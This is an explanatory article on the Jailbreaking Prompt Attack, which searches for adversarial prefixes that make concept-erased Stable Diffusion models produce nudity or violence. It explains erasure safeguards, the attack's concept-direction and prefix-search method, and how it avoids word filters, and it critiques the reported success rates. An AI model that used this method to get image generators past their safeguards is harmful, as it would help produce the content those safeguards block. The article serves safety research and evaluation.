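# Jailbreaking Prompt Attack (JPA) against concept-erased text-to-image models

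## How image generators are kept from drawing forbidden content

The Jailbreaking Prompt Attack (JPA) is an automated test of the safeguards on text-to-image models, programs that turn a written description into a picture. It searches for a short piece of text that, when placed in front of a prompt, leads a model to draw something its safeguards should block. Ma, Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University, UC San Diego and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* in April 2024. The final version appeared in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a volume of papers from a computational linguistics conference.

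### From prompt to picture

Following one prompt through Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose code and weights anyone can download, shows where a safeguard can be placed. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes the three networks that generate the image: a text encoder, a U-Net and a decoder.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector for each. Together these vectors form the text embedding. Stable Diffusion version 1 uses the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, whose weights stayed fixed while the rest of the system trained, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the model. CLIP was developed earlier, in work on matching pictures with captions.

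The U-Net in Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. This design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), in which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image and restores it, and then ran the part of the process that needs the most computation on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses a 512-by-512 image to a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each point, a forty-eighth of the original count. Generation begins with a grid of random noise. The U-Net estimates the noise in the grid, the sampler subtracts a portion of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, usually about 50 times. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the cleaned grid into a picture.

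The prompt enters at every one of these steps, through layers known as cross-attention. Each point of the half-finished picture yields a query vector (Q), and each token of the text embedding yields a key (K) and a value (V). With d as the length of the query and key vectors, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Cross-attention compares each query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. Given the prompt "a red car on a beach", the token "car" gets a large weight at the points in the image where a car is forming. A token's weights across the image form its attention map.

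Stable Diffusion then amplifies the effect of the text with classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. While training version 1.4, the developers withheld the text in 10% of cases, so the same U-Net can estimate noise with a prompt or without one. During sampling it does both, and the sampler combines the results:

ε′ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

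Here z is the current grid, c the text embedding, ε(z) the estimate without text, ε(z, c) the estimate with it, and s the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted estimate. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the sampler also moves away from the unprompted estimate. CompVis' sample code sets s to 7.5. If one number in the grid has an unprompted estimate of 0.2 and a prompted one of 0.3, the guided value comes out at 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z), with s = 1 + w.)

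The bracketed term is a direction that represents the prompt's effect. Most of the erasure methods below compute this direction for an unwanted concept and steer generation in the opposite direction.

### Blocking a picture or changing it

A safety checker sits outside the generator and stops the user from getting a picture if it flags the prompt or the image. Ma and colleagues consider three kinds. A text-based checker looks for sensitive words in the prompt before generation. An image-based checker runs a classifier on the finished picture. A text-image checker compares the picture with written descriptions of forbidden content, and Stable Diffusion comes with one of these. According to Boykis (2022), this filter converts the finished image into a CLIP vector, measures its cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) to 17 fixed concept vectors, and shows the user a black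 box if any similarity exceeds a threshold.

Word lists are a weak defence even when users are not attacking the model. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion into a benchmark named Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet version 1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time. The bundled image filter is a separate component in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* file listing, and anyone who runs the model at home can leave it out. It also raises many false alarms, so Schramowski and colleagues did not use it for their measurements, according to the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023).

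Developers can also retrain the model on filtered images. This took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with nudity from version 2.0, about half the 796 from version 1.4.

Concept erasure is an alternative that takes fewer resources. It usually means fine-tuning a trained model so that a prompt for the unwanted concept produces something benign, which is how *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it. Ma and colleagues use the wider term "removal methods", which also covers techniques that change the sampling and leave the weights alone. Either way, the user still gets a picture, but without the concept. Ma and colleagues tested JPA on four removal methods.

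### Steering away during sampling

The simplest of the four is negative prompting, which the JPA paper abbreviates SD-NP. Users of Stable Diffusion had long typed unwanted things into a second prompt box; as a safeguard, the operator fills that box in. The only change is in the guidance formula, where the estimate for the negative prompt n replaces the estimate without text:

ε′ = ε(z, n) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

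With a scale above 1, each step now moves towards the prompt and away from n. The weights of the text encoder and the U-Net stay the same. Schramowski and colleagues found that this method changes the whole picture, even where only a detail was objectionable, and users can't use the negative prompt for their own purposes when it serves as a safeguard. Negative prompts can also miss unwanted content. In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the prompt "a photo of a mango", which kept producing dogs because people name their dogs Mango. They argue that a negative prompt against dogs would not solve the problem, since Mango is a popular name for cats too.

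Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is the more careful version of the same idea. At each step the U-Net makes three estimates: without text, with the user's prompt c, and with a fixed safety text u, a string of twenty terms for unwanted content. The guidance formula gains a correction γ:

ε′ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

The factor μ is set separately for each number in the grid and determines where the correction applies. SLD subtracts the safety estimate from the prompt estimate, and if the difference is at or above a threshold λ, μ is zero and no correction is made. Schramowski and colleagues take a difference below λ to mean that the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content. In that case, μ grows with the absolute difference times a safety scale, up to a ceiling of 1. (Their printed formula uses a maximum, but the surrounding text describes a ceiling.)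 To limit the damage to harmless pictures, a warm-up period delays the correction until the composition has settled, and a momentum term strengthens the correction where its direction stays the same from step to step.

These settings determine how strongly SLD steers images away from unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues published four sets, and the JPA paper names the three strongest. The table shows them with the original 2022 measurements on I2P. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how different two sets of images are, here the model's output and a standard collection of photographs. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

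| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| SLD Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| SLD Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The true rate for Max may be close to zero rather than 9%, because the classifiers behind these figures wrongly flag images about 9% of the time. Max has no warm-up and a threshold so high that the correction applies to nearly everything, so its images often differ from the originals as much as those made with a negative prompt. Although FID rose, human raters judged SLD's images as good as or better than the originals in roughly 63% of comparisons.

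SLD requires no training and does not change the text encoder, so it is quick to deploy, but anyone with a copy of the weights can disable it just as quickly.

### Changing the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, answers that weakness by moving the steering from sampling into training. It needs the name of the concept and no pictures at all. The procedure keeps two copies of the U-Net, one frozen and one that it will edit, and repeats a short cycle:

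1. The editable copy partly denoises a random grid under the concept's name, c, which gives a half-finished image x.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in x twice, once with c and once without text.
3. The procedure combines the two into a target, ε*(x) − η · [ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)], where the asterisk marks the frozen copy and η sets the strength.
4. It adjusts the editable copy so that its own estimate for c moves closer to the target.

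The training target is the guidance formula with a minus sign. After 1,000 updates, a prompt that names the concept c steers the edited model away from it, with no special sampling rule. Training aims to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model would associate it with c.

The effect of erasure depends on which weights are edited. Gandikota and colleagues' ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the model. Erasing Van Gogh this way removes his style when a prompt names him and barely affects other artists' styles. Their ESD-u variant changes everything in the U-Net except cross-attention. It also weakened features of Van Gogh's style in other painters' work. This broader effect is a drawback when erasing an artist's style but useful for nudity, which can appear even when no word in the prompt refers to it. Neither variant edits the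 text encoder. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues also report a trade-off between completely erasing a whole class of objects and leaving neighbouring concepts intact.

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is sound against someone who would delete a filter or skip a correction step, because there is no separate component to remove. It is much less clear that the claim holds against someone who keeps the edited model and changes the prompt. Training corrects only the model's response to the concept's name, and how far that correction spreads to other wordings has to be tested.

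Forget-Me-Not (FMN) suppresses a concept by reducing the U-Net's attention to the tokens that stand for it. Zhang and colleagues start with a handful of pictures of the concept, which the model itself can generate, and a prompt that names it. The procedure adds a random amount of noise to a picture, runs the U-Net on it, and extracts the attention maps for those tokens. The loss is the sum of the squared values in those maps. Training the U-Net to lower this loss weakens the word's effect on the picture, even though the word remains in the prompt. As few as 35 updates can suffice, which takes about 30 seconds. In a later workshop version, *Forget-Me-Not* (2024), setting the same attention scores to zero during sampling was enough to make the concept fade.

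When a concept is hard to describe in words, FMN can first run textual inversion, which searches for a token vector that best reproduces a set of pictures. This vector only helps locate the concept. Fine-tuning still changes only the U-Net and leaves the text encoder's weights as they were. Inversion does not always help, since forgetting "airplane" worked with the plain word but failed with the inverted token. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that abstract concepts are difficult for the method and that some need manual tuning.

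Zhang and colleagues also checked the result with textual inversion, and the outcome is less reassuring than the generated images. Before and after forgetting, they searched for the token vector that matched a set of photographs of a concept, passed it through the text encoder, and measured its cosine similarity to the embedding of the concept's name. The similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk and from 0.972 to 0.899 for zebras. They count any decrease as successful forgetting, but similarities this high are weak evidence that the link between the concept and its name is gone. They had rejected the cruder method of deleting a word from the model's vocabulary for a related reason, because inversion can recover the concept without the word.

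In an earlier version of the JPA paper, Ma and colleagues trace all these methods back to classifier-free guidance. That fits SD-NP, SLD and ESD, whose formulas contain the guidance bracket, but not FMN, whose loss has no such term. A later distinction, from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), describes the difference better. It separates erasure that makes a concept less likely to appear from erasure that interferes with the model's internal guidance towards it. ESD's stated goal is to make the concept less likely to appear, while FMN's loss acts on the internal guidance.

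### What earlier attacks need to see

Ma and colleagues compare JPA with five earlier attacks and sort them by the access they need to the target model. White-box attacks, such as P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk ("UnlearnDiff" in the JPA paper), use the model's internals. P4D tunes a prompt until the noise predicted by the target's U-Net matches that of an unprotected model, while UnlearnDiffAtk tunes it until the predicted noise matches standard Gaussian noise. Both need the U-Net, so neither can run against an online service that keeps its model private.

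The other three count as black-box attacks. SneakyPrompt only needs to query the target repeatedly and observe its outputs. QF-Attack manipulates the output of a text encoder without running the image generator, and Ring-A-Bell also searches for its prompts using only a text encoder.

The label "black-box" fits those two only loosely when the target is Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for attackers who see the generated images and have no access to the model's parameters. The first network in Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP ViT-L/14, is public, and all four erasure methods leave it unchanged, so an attacker who downloads it has an exact copy of part of the target.

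## How the attack builds a prompt

JPA exploits the text encoder, which the four removal methods do not change. Ma and colleagues argue that forbidden concepts remain in the text embedding space after erasure, so an attacker can locate a concept there and bring it back with ordinary tokens. An unchanged encoder necessarily preserves the concept's embedding, so experiments need to test whether the protected U-Net still generates the concept when it receives a suitable embedding.

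### Adding back what a safeguard subtracts

Ma and colleagues explain in an early version of the paper that the idea came from classifier-free guidance. In the published version, they summarise concept removal as replacing the predicted noise ε(p_t) with ε(p_t) − ε(c), where p_t is the user's original prompt and c is the unwanted concept. If a safeguard subtracts a concept, an attacker might be able to cancel the subtraction by adding the concept to the prompt.

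The idea that JPA's addition cancels the safeguard's subtraction is more an analogy than a derivation. The safeguard subtracts noise estimates, which are the U-Net's output, while JPA adds to the text embedding, which is an input. Many nonlinear layers lie between them, so the addition need not cancel the subtraction.

Before searching for any words, Ma and colleagues added the concept to a prompt's embedding in increasing amounts and passed the result straight to a U-Net with a safeguard. The pictures gradually took on the concept and kept the rest of the scene. The technique also worked for ordinary concepts. These few chosen pictures show that a protected U-Net can still respond to the concept, but they don't establish a success rate.

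An online service accepts only text, so its users can't enter an embedding directly. JPA therefore has to determine a target embedding and then find text whose embedding is close to it.

### From pairs of opposites to a target embedding

To represent a concept as a vector, JPA takes words for the concept and pairs each with its opposite. The concept direction r is the average difference between their embeddings:

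r = (1/N) Σ [T(rᵢ⁺) − T(rᵢ⁻)]

T is the text encoder, rᵢ⁺ is a word for the concept, rᵢ⁻ is its opposite, and N is the number of pairs. Subtraction largely removes what the two words have in common, such as "snowy" and "snowless" both being adjectives about weather.

The difference between two words also includes features unrelated to the concept, such as one word being rarer or more literary than the other. These features vary from pair to pair, so averaging partly cancels them while preserving the concept. Ma and colleagues report that a single pair can work but that the average of several better reflects the concept. They think the method works because the encoder learned regular relations between meanings during pre-training, and they give the example that "man" relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "queen".

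ChatGPT supplies the word pairs. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation because someone has to prompt ChatGPT outside the automated procedure. The limitation is small in practice because the direction depends only on the concept, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it for every prompt.

JPA then adds the direction to the embedding of the original prompt:

T(p_r) = T(p_t) + λr

T(p_r) denotes the target embedding, which the attack tries to reach with a real prompt. The notation is a little misleading because p_r is not a prompt that anyone has written. The number λ sets how much of the concept to add.

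λ controls how far the target moves from the original prompt toward the added concept. Suppose we add "snowy" to the prompt "a house by a lake", using invented embeddings with only two coordinates. The prompt's embedding is (1, 0). One pair of opposites differs by (0.3, 0.8) and another by (−0.1, 1.0), so the average difference is r = (0.1, 0.9), almost entirely along the second coordinate. With λ = 1, the target is (1, 0) + (0.1, 0.9) = (1.1, 0.9). With λ = 3, it is (1, 0) + 3 × (0.1, 0.9) = (1.3, 2.7).

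| λ | Target embedding | Cosine similarity to the original prompt | Cosine similarity to the "snowy" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (1.3, 2.7) | 0.43 | 0.94 |

At λ = 1 the target is about equally close to the house and the snow, and at λ = 3 it is mostly snow. A larger λ therefore adds more of the concept but preserves less of the original prompt. If λ kept growing, the target would eventually point in the "snowy" direction regardless of the prompt. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers for each token, and the U-Net responds to them nonlinearly, so this example can't predict which value works best, which Ma and colleagues determined by testing.

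### Searching for a prefix

Usually no text has an embedding that exactly equals the target, so JPA looks for the closest match among prompts that consist of k new tokens followed by the unchanged original prompt.

p_a = [v₁, …, v_k, p₁, …, p_n]

Here p₁ to p_n are the tokens of the original prompt, and v₁ to v_k are the adversarial prefix. The search begins with random tokens and changes only the prefix. Its objective is to make the cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and the target as high as possible:

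maximise T(p_a) · T(p_r) / (|T(p_a)| |T(p_r)|)

Keeping the original words helps preserve the scene, so the prefix only has to add the missing concept. In the example with λ = 1, a prefix that moves the prompt's embedding from (1, 0) to (1.0, 0.2) gives it a similarity of 0.88 to the target. A second prefix that moves it to (1.0, 0.6) gives a similarity of 0.99, so the search would choose the second prefix. This comparison requires no image, so each step takes much less computation than generating and inspecting one.

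An effective prefix is hard to find because there are so many possibilities. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so even three added tokens allow about 120 trillion combinations. Neural networks are normally tuned with gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in each number. This doesn't work directly for choosing tokens, because one token can only be swapped for another, not changed by a tiny amount.

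Ma and colleagues get round this with what they call soft assignment. During the search, each position in the prefix holds a blend of the entire vocabulary instead of one token. Every token k has a score vᵢₖ at position i, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

embed[i] = Σₖ wᵢₖ Eₖ, where wᵢₖ = exp(vᵢₖ) / Σₕ exp(vᵢₕ)

Eₖ is the vector that the encoder's first layer stores for token k. In a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the second score slightly would slightly change the blend and its similarity to the target. The attack can therefore calculate a gradient through the text encoder and adjust all the scores at once. It uses projected gradient descent, a standard technique in adversarial attack research that follows the gradient while keeping the result within set limits.

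When the search ends, JPA keeps only the highest-scoring token at each position. This produces text that a person can type, though it often looks like noise. If the final weights at a position are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the search has been improving a mixture of three tokens, but the prompt will contain just one of them. The published objective doesn't push the weights towards a single token, so the finished prompt can be further from the target than the mixture was.

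### Keeping listed words out of the prefix

Without constraints, the search tends to choose explicit words because their embeddings lie closest to the concept direction. In the example, the obvious way to add snow is to use the word "snowy". For a forbidden concept, even a simple text filter could block a prompt containing such an explicit word.

JPA therefore has a list of sensitive words that the prefix may not contain. In each round, before updating the scores, it replaces the gradients for those words with extreme values, so the update drives their weights close to zero. On their project page, Ma and colleagues instead describe assigning a large negative value to the words' scores, which has the same effect. The search then has to approach the target with tokens that are not on the list. If "snowy" were excluded, it would look for other tokens that move the embedding the same way.

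The attack relies on such tokens. A word filter checks how a prompt is spelled, but the U-Net uses the prompt's embedding, and many different spellings can have similar embeddings. Ma and colleagues noticed that the search often returned character codes for emoji, some of which suggested the forbidden concept. They see this as a weakness in filters that cover only words, and say that developers could use the attack to find such hidden associations.

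The exclusion covers only the words that the attacker thought to list, and the operator of an online service may have a longer list or use a trained classifier. It also applies only to the prefix, so any blocked word in the original prompt remains. This matters less in the benchmark that Ma and colleagues used, because few of its prompts contain explicit language. The objective also doesn't account for filters that inspect the finished image, so nothing in it would make an image classifier miss a concept that JPA brings back.

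### What "black-box" means here

JPA's objective includes a text encoder but no U-Net. The attacker runs this encoder locally as a surrogate for the target system's encoder, and needs its weights to calculate gradients. So the search is white-box with respect to the surrogate, and black-box only with respect to the rest of the target.

The default surrogate is CLIP ViT-L/14, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on Stable Diffusion's own text encoder, and therefore on some of its internal parameters. The criticism applies equally to JPA in its default form, and they ask whether their method is "truly black-box". To test this, they repeat the attack with BERT and T5, which were trained on text alone and are not used in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prefix reaches the target only as text, which the target's own encoder converts into different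 vectors. Success would show that the prefix still conveys the concept when the encoder changes, a much stronger result than success with a copy of the target's encoder.

*CAHS-Attack* (2025), which searches for small changes to a prompt that make the picture lose its meaning, is more explicit about this kind of access. It assumes that the attacker has CLIP's text encoder but not Stable Diffusion's parameters or gradients, which is also JPA's default setting. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) introduces a later attack on erased models that also uses embeddings to choose its words. It avoids BERT because it argues that text-only embeddings do not capture how things look, and instead uses two encoders trained on both pictures and text. By that reasoning, BERT and T5 are a hard test for JPA, which also makes them a useful one.

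Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that the attack "does not require the presence of a target model". The formulas support this, since none of them includes the target's images or responses. An attacker can run the search offline for a set number of rounds, without querying the target, and submit only the finished prompt.

The pseudocode in the appendix of the published paper lists the target model among the inputs and checks the current prompt against it in every round, stopping when the check returns 1. According to the main text, 1 means that a safety checker has flagged the prompt, which would be an odd point to stop. In the early version by Ma and colleagues, 1 means that the image contains the forbidden content, which makes sense because the search then ends once the attack has worked. An attack that follows the pseudocode exactly would therefore query the target repeatedly, but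 it would use the results only to decide when to stop, not to choose tokens, and it would not use the target's gradients.

In the early version, Ma and colleagues describe a further step for online services. They first attacked a copy of Stable Diffusion protected by ESD, then tried the most effective prompts on the services. This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker searches for prompts on a model they control before using them on the target. The attacker doesn't need to query the service during the search, but selecting the prompts requires the output of a complete image generator.

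### What JPA shares with Ring-A-Bell

The text encoder was a known weak point before JPA. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023), which introduced QF-Attack, found that adding five characters to a prompt could be enough to change what Stable Diffusion draws. It also identified the dimensions of the text embedding that most influence a chosen part of the picture. Ma and colleagues cite this lack of robustness as motivation for JPA.

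JPA's closest relative is Ring-A-Bell, which Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, six months before the first version of the JPA paper. Ring-A-Bell also subtracts the embeddings of paired texts that differ in one concept, averages the differences, and adds the result to a prompt's embedding with an adjustable strength. Its two equations are the same as JPA's apart from the symbols. The reasoning is also similar, as Hsu and colleagues suspected that safeguards break the link between a concept and its obvious words but leave implicit associations in place. Ma and colleagues acknowledge Ring-A-Bell as an inspiration in the early version of their paper. The concept direction and the target embedding are therefore not new in JPA, and its contribution is how it turns the target into text.

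JPA adds a prefix to the original prompt, whereas Ring-A-Bell replaces the prompt with a new one that preserves the scene only if the new tokens happen to encode it. JPA measures closeness to the target by cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the vectors. Ring-A-Bell minimises squared distance, which also depends on their length. In the snow example, the point (2.2, 1.8) has a cosine similarity of 1 to the target (1.1, 0.9), but its squared distance from the target is 2.02.

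Ring-A-Bell also uses a different search method from JPA. Its genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidate prompts, recombines and randomly alters them, and retains the best. Hsu and colleagues compared it with PeZ, an existing gradient-based method for finding prompts, and neither was consistently better. For nudity, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 36% of prompts against ESD, compared with 12% for PeZ, but against negative prompting PeZ succeeded on 57% and the genetic algorithm on 35%. Using gradients therefore does not guarantee a more effective attack, and any advantage of JPA has to come from the combination of its parts.

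JPA excludes sensitive words during its search for a prompt, which removes the need for manual editing afterwards. Ring-A-Bell has no such step, so Hsu and colleagues had to alter sensitive words by hand to get its prompts past the filters of most of the online services they tried. They sometimes also added harmless text to dilute the prompt.

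## What the attack achieved in tests

Ma and colleagues tested JPA on Stable Diffusion under six protections: ESD, FMN, negative prompting (SD-NP) and the three strongest settings of SLD. The starting prompts came from I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts. For nudity, they used the same 142 prompts as the UnlearnDiffAtk study, and for violence, 90 prompts with a violence level above 90%.

Two existing classifiers labeled the pictures. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and a picture counted as nudity if NudeNet found any body part on a short list. Q16 flags a broader range of inappropriate pictures, including those with blood or violence. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts whose picture the classifier flags, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the ASR.

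### Success rates on nudity

| Protected model | No attack | Random baseline | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | JPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 10.56% | 38.03% | 51.00% | 53.30% | 67.16% |
| FMN | 66.90% | 96.47% | 96.48% | 94.21% | 97.01% |
| SLD-Max | 3.79% | 48.59% | 56.34% | 57.57% | 62.04% |
| SLD-Strong | 13.38% | 54.23% | 61.97% | 69.05% | 71.83% |
| SLD-Medium | 26.76% | 75.35% | 76.76% | 87.65% | 90.85% |
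| SD-NP | 12.09% | 33.33% | 38.02% | 56.97% | 64.79% |

JPA had the highest rate on every model except FMN, where P4D reached 97.74%. We can learn little about any attack from the FMN results, because two thirds of the prompts produced nudity without an attack. Hsu and colleagues had already concluded from their own tests that FMN does not effectively remove nudity.

The most informative comparison is with the random baseline, which adds randomly chosen text to the prompt without using a concept direction or target embedding. On ESD, random text raises the rate from 10.56% to 38.03%, and JPA raises it another 29 points. Random text alone therefore produces about half of JPA's total gain on ESD, and 70% or more on the three SLD settings. JPA's search makes the biggest difference on ESD and SD-NP, where it beats random text by about 30 points.

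An erased model that sometimes fails by chance will look weak against any attack that gets many tries, even a random one. Ma and colleagues report that the random baseline took an average of 29.08 minutes per prompt. Picking random text takes almost no time, so the baseline presumably generated pictures for many different prefixes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who introduced UnlearnDiffAtk in *To Generate or Not?*, gave random text a budget of 40 steps and recorded a 57.75% success rate on ESD. They also kept the prompt fixed and changed only the random starting noise, and an average of 14.01% of those attempts produced nudity. That is the rate for a single attempt, so the share of prompts that would succeed at least once in 40 attempts could be much higher.

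This also complicates the comparison with Ring-A-Bell. Ma and colleagues used its "Union" variant, which counts a prompt as a success if any of three configurations works. If the experiments followed JPA's pseudocode, which checks the target in every round, JPA had many more than three chances. Otherwise, the three chances should have favoured Ring-A-Bell, which would make JPA's lead more impressive.

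### Sample size and missing prompts

JPA's success rate on ESD, about 67%, comes from about 140 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 75%. JPA leads Ring-A-Bell by 14 points on ESD and 8 on SD-NP, but by only 3 to 4.5 on the three SLD settings. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be up to 6 points, so only the ESD lead clearly exceeds the noise. Both attacks started from the same prompts, so a paired comparison might detect smaller differences, but it would require the outcome for each prompt. JPA scored higher on all six models, which is some evidence in its favour, but weaker evidence than six independent tests would give, because the prompts are the same and three of the models are versions of SLD.

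The main result, 67.16%, also can't come from the stated 142 prompts, since 95 successes would give 66.90% and 96 would give 67.61%. It fits 90 successes out of 134, and the FMN rate fits 130 out of 134. The rates for SLD-Strong, SLD-Medium and SD-NP fit 142 prompts. The SLD-Max rate fits neither total, but would fit 85 successes out of 137.

Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. If eight prompts are missing from the ESD result, the true rate is between 63.4% (all eight failed) and 69.0% (all eight succeeded). Neither rate would change the ranking, but the lower one would reduce the lead over Ring-A-Bell to about 10 points.

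### How the rival attacks did in their own papers

In the JPA paper, Ma and colleagues report 51.00% for UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD. Zhang and colleagues, who developed UnlearnDiffAtk, report 76.05%, which is higher than JPA's 67.16%. The gap is similar for UnlearnDiffAtk on SLD-Max, where Ma and colleagues report 56.34% and Zhang and colleagues report 82.39%. Ma and colleagues also report a much lower figure for P4D on ESD, 45.86% compared with Zhang and colleagues' 69.71%.

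This does not show that UnlearnDiffAtk is the stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues detected nudity for 20.42% of the unattacked prompts on ESD, about twice the 10.56% in the JPA paper, even though both teams used 142 prompts from the same benchmark. Their copy of ESD may have erased nudity less thoroughly, or their detector settings may have been more sensitive, and either would raise the rates for every attack. The ranking in the JPA paper therefore holds only for its own set-up, and the claim that JPA beats white-box attacks needs to be tested with the same erased model and detector for both.

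Prefix length also affects the results. UnlearnDiffAtk adds five tokens by default, while JPA's main results use seven. When Ma and colleagues varied the length, JPA's ASR was 22.48% with one token, 49.61% with five and 67.16% with seven, then fell to about 58% with nine or eleven. So with five tokens each, JPA and UnlearnDiffAtk have nearly the same ASR. Extra tokens might not help UnlearnDiffAtk, whose ASR stayed between 71% and 76% when Zhang and colleagues tried different lengths. But JPA's advantage on ESD depends on the longer prefix. The main results also use the best-scoring length, apparently chosen on the same prompts, which tends to produce a higher ASR than new prompts would.

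Ring-A-Bell's results also differ between papers, though less consistently. Hsu and colleagues tested its Union variant on 95 nudity prompts and found attack success rates of 55.79% on ESD and 57.89% on SLD-Max, close to the figures in the JPA paper. On SLD-Strong and SLD-Medium they found 86.32% and 100%, both above JPA's rates. Because the prompts were different, these results don't show that Ring-A-Bell is better on those models, but they do show that a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

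### Violence

For violence, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the test barely separates them. JPA's success rate ranged from 93.10% on SLD-Strong to 100% on FMN and SD-NP, while random text scored between 83.33% and 100%. On ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk slightly outperformed JPA, with 98.87% against 97.85%. The attacks differed much only on SLD-Max, where JPA reached 94.28%, Ring-A-Bell 91.11% and random text 83.33%.

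Ma and colleagues suggest that violence is difficult to remove because it is a broad concept. Their choice of the most violent prompts probably contributed as well. Even without an attack, Q16 flagged about half of the pictures from ESD and 84.44% of those from SD-NP. Hsu and colleagues used 250 prompts chosen by a looser rule, and Ring-A-Bell's Union variant succeeded on only 40.4% of them against SLD-Max, less than half its success rate against SLD-Max in the JPA paper.

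### Is the attack controllable?

The paper's title calls JPA "controllable", meaning that λ, the amount of the concept added, determines how strongly the concept appears in the picture. The sample images show such a gradation.

The success rates show no such trend. As λ rises from 1 to 6, the rates on ESD are 64.43%, 64.17%, 67.16%, 59.15%, 63.43% and 65.67%. Ma and colleagues interpret this as an improvement up to a threshold, but the rates span only about two standard errors. The first version of their paper described λ as having no significant effect, which fits these numbers better. Even the dip to 59.15% may come from a different total, because that rate fits 84 out of 142, while most of the others fit a total of 134.

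This doesn't refute the claim, because ASR records only whether the concept appears, not how much of it appears. Testing for control would require a graded score for each picture at each value of λ. There is some evidence that the parameter matters in some settings from Ring-A-Bell, which has the same adjustable strength in its target embedding. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, raising the strength made no consistent difference for nudity on ESD, but for violence on SLD-Strong it steadily raised the success rate from 36.4% to 50%. For JPA, the only evidence is a few sample images.

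### Is the attack universal?

To show that the attack is "universal", Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with the text-only encoders BERT and T5. The attack success rate fell from 67.17% with CLIP to 40.92% with BERT and 48.66% with T5. These are drops of 26 and 19 points, though Ma and colleagues describe the decrease as slight.

If the BERT and T5 tests also ran on ESD, as the matching CLIP result suggests, the random-text baseline on the same model was 38.03%. BERT scored 3 points higher, which is well within the noise, so there is no good evidence that searching with BERT works better than adding random text. T5 scored almost 11 points higher, which is more promising but still less than two standard errors. These results don't support the claim that any text encoder will work. Most of JPA's advantage over random text seems to require an encoder that matches the target's, or at least one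 trained on pictures as well as text. Ma and colleagues did not test these two possibilities separately.

### Do the pictures keep the original scene?

Ma and colleagues want JPA's pictures to resemble what the original prompts would have produced without protection, because an attack could otherwise score well by producing the same forbidden picture for every prompt. They measure this with FID, comparing the attack's pictures with 1,000 that unprotected Stable Diffusion made from the same group of prompts. A lower score means a closer match. For nudity, JPA has the lowest FID on all six models. On ESD it scores 131.11, against 144.26 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 150.37 for random text and 152.45 for Ring-A-Bell.

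FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it doesn't measure whether a particular picture matches its prompt. Swapping the pictures for two prompts would leave the score unchanged. FID is also unreliable for small sets. The standard version compares the averages and correlations of 2,048 image features, and 142 pictures are too few to estimate these well.

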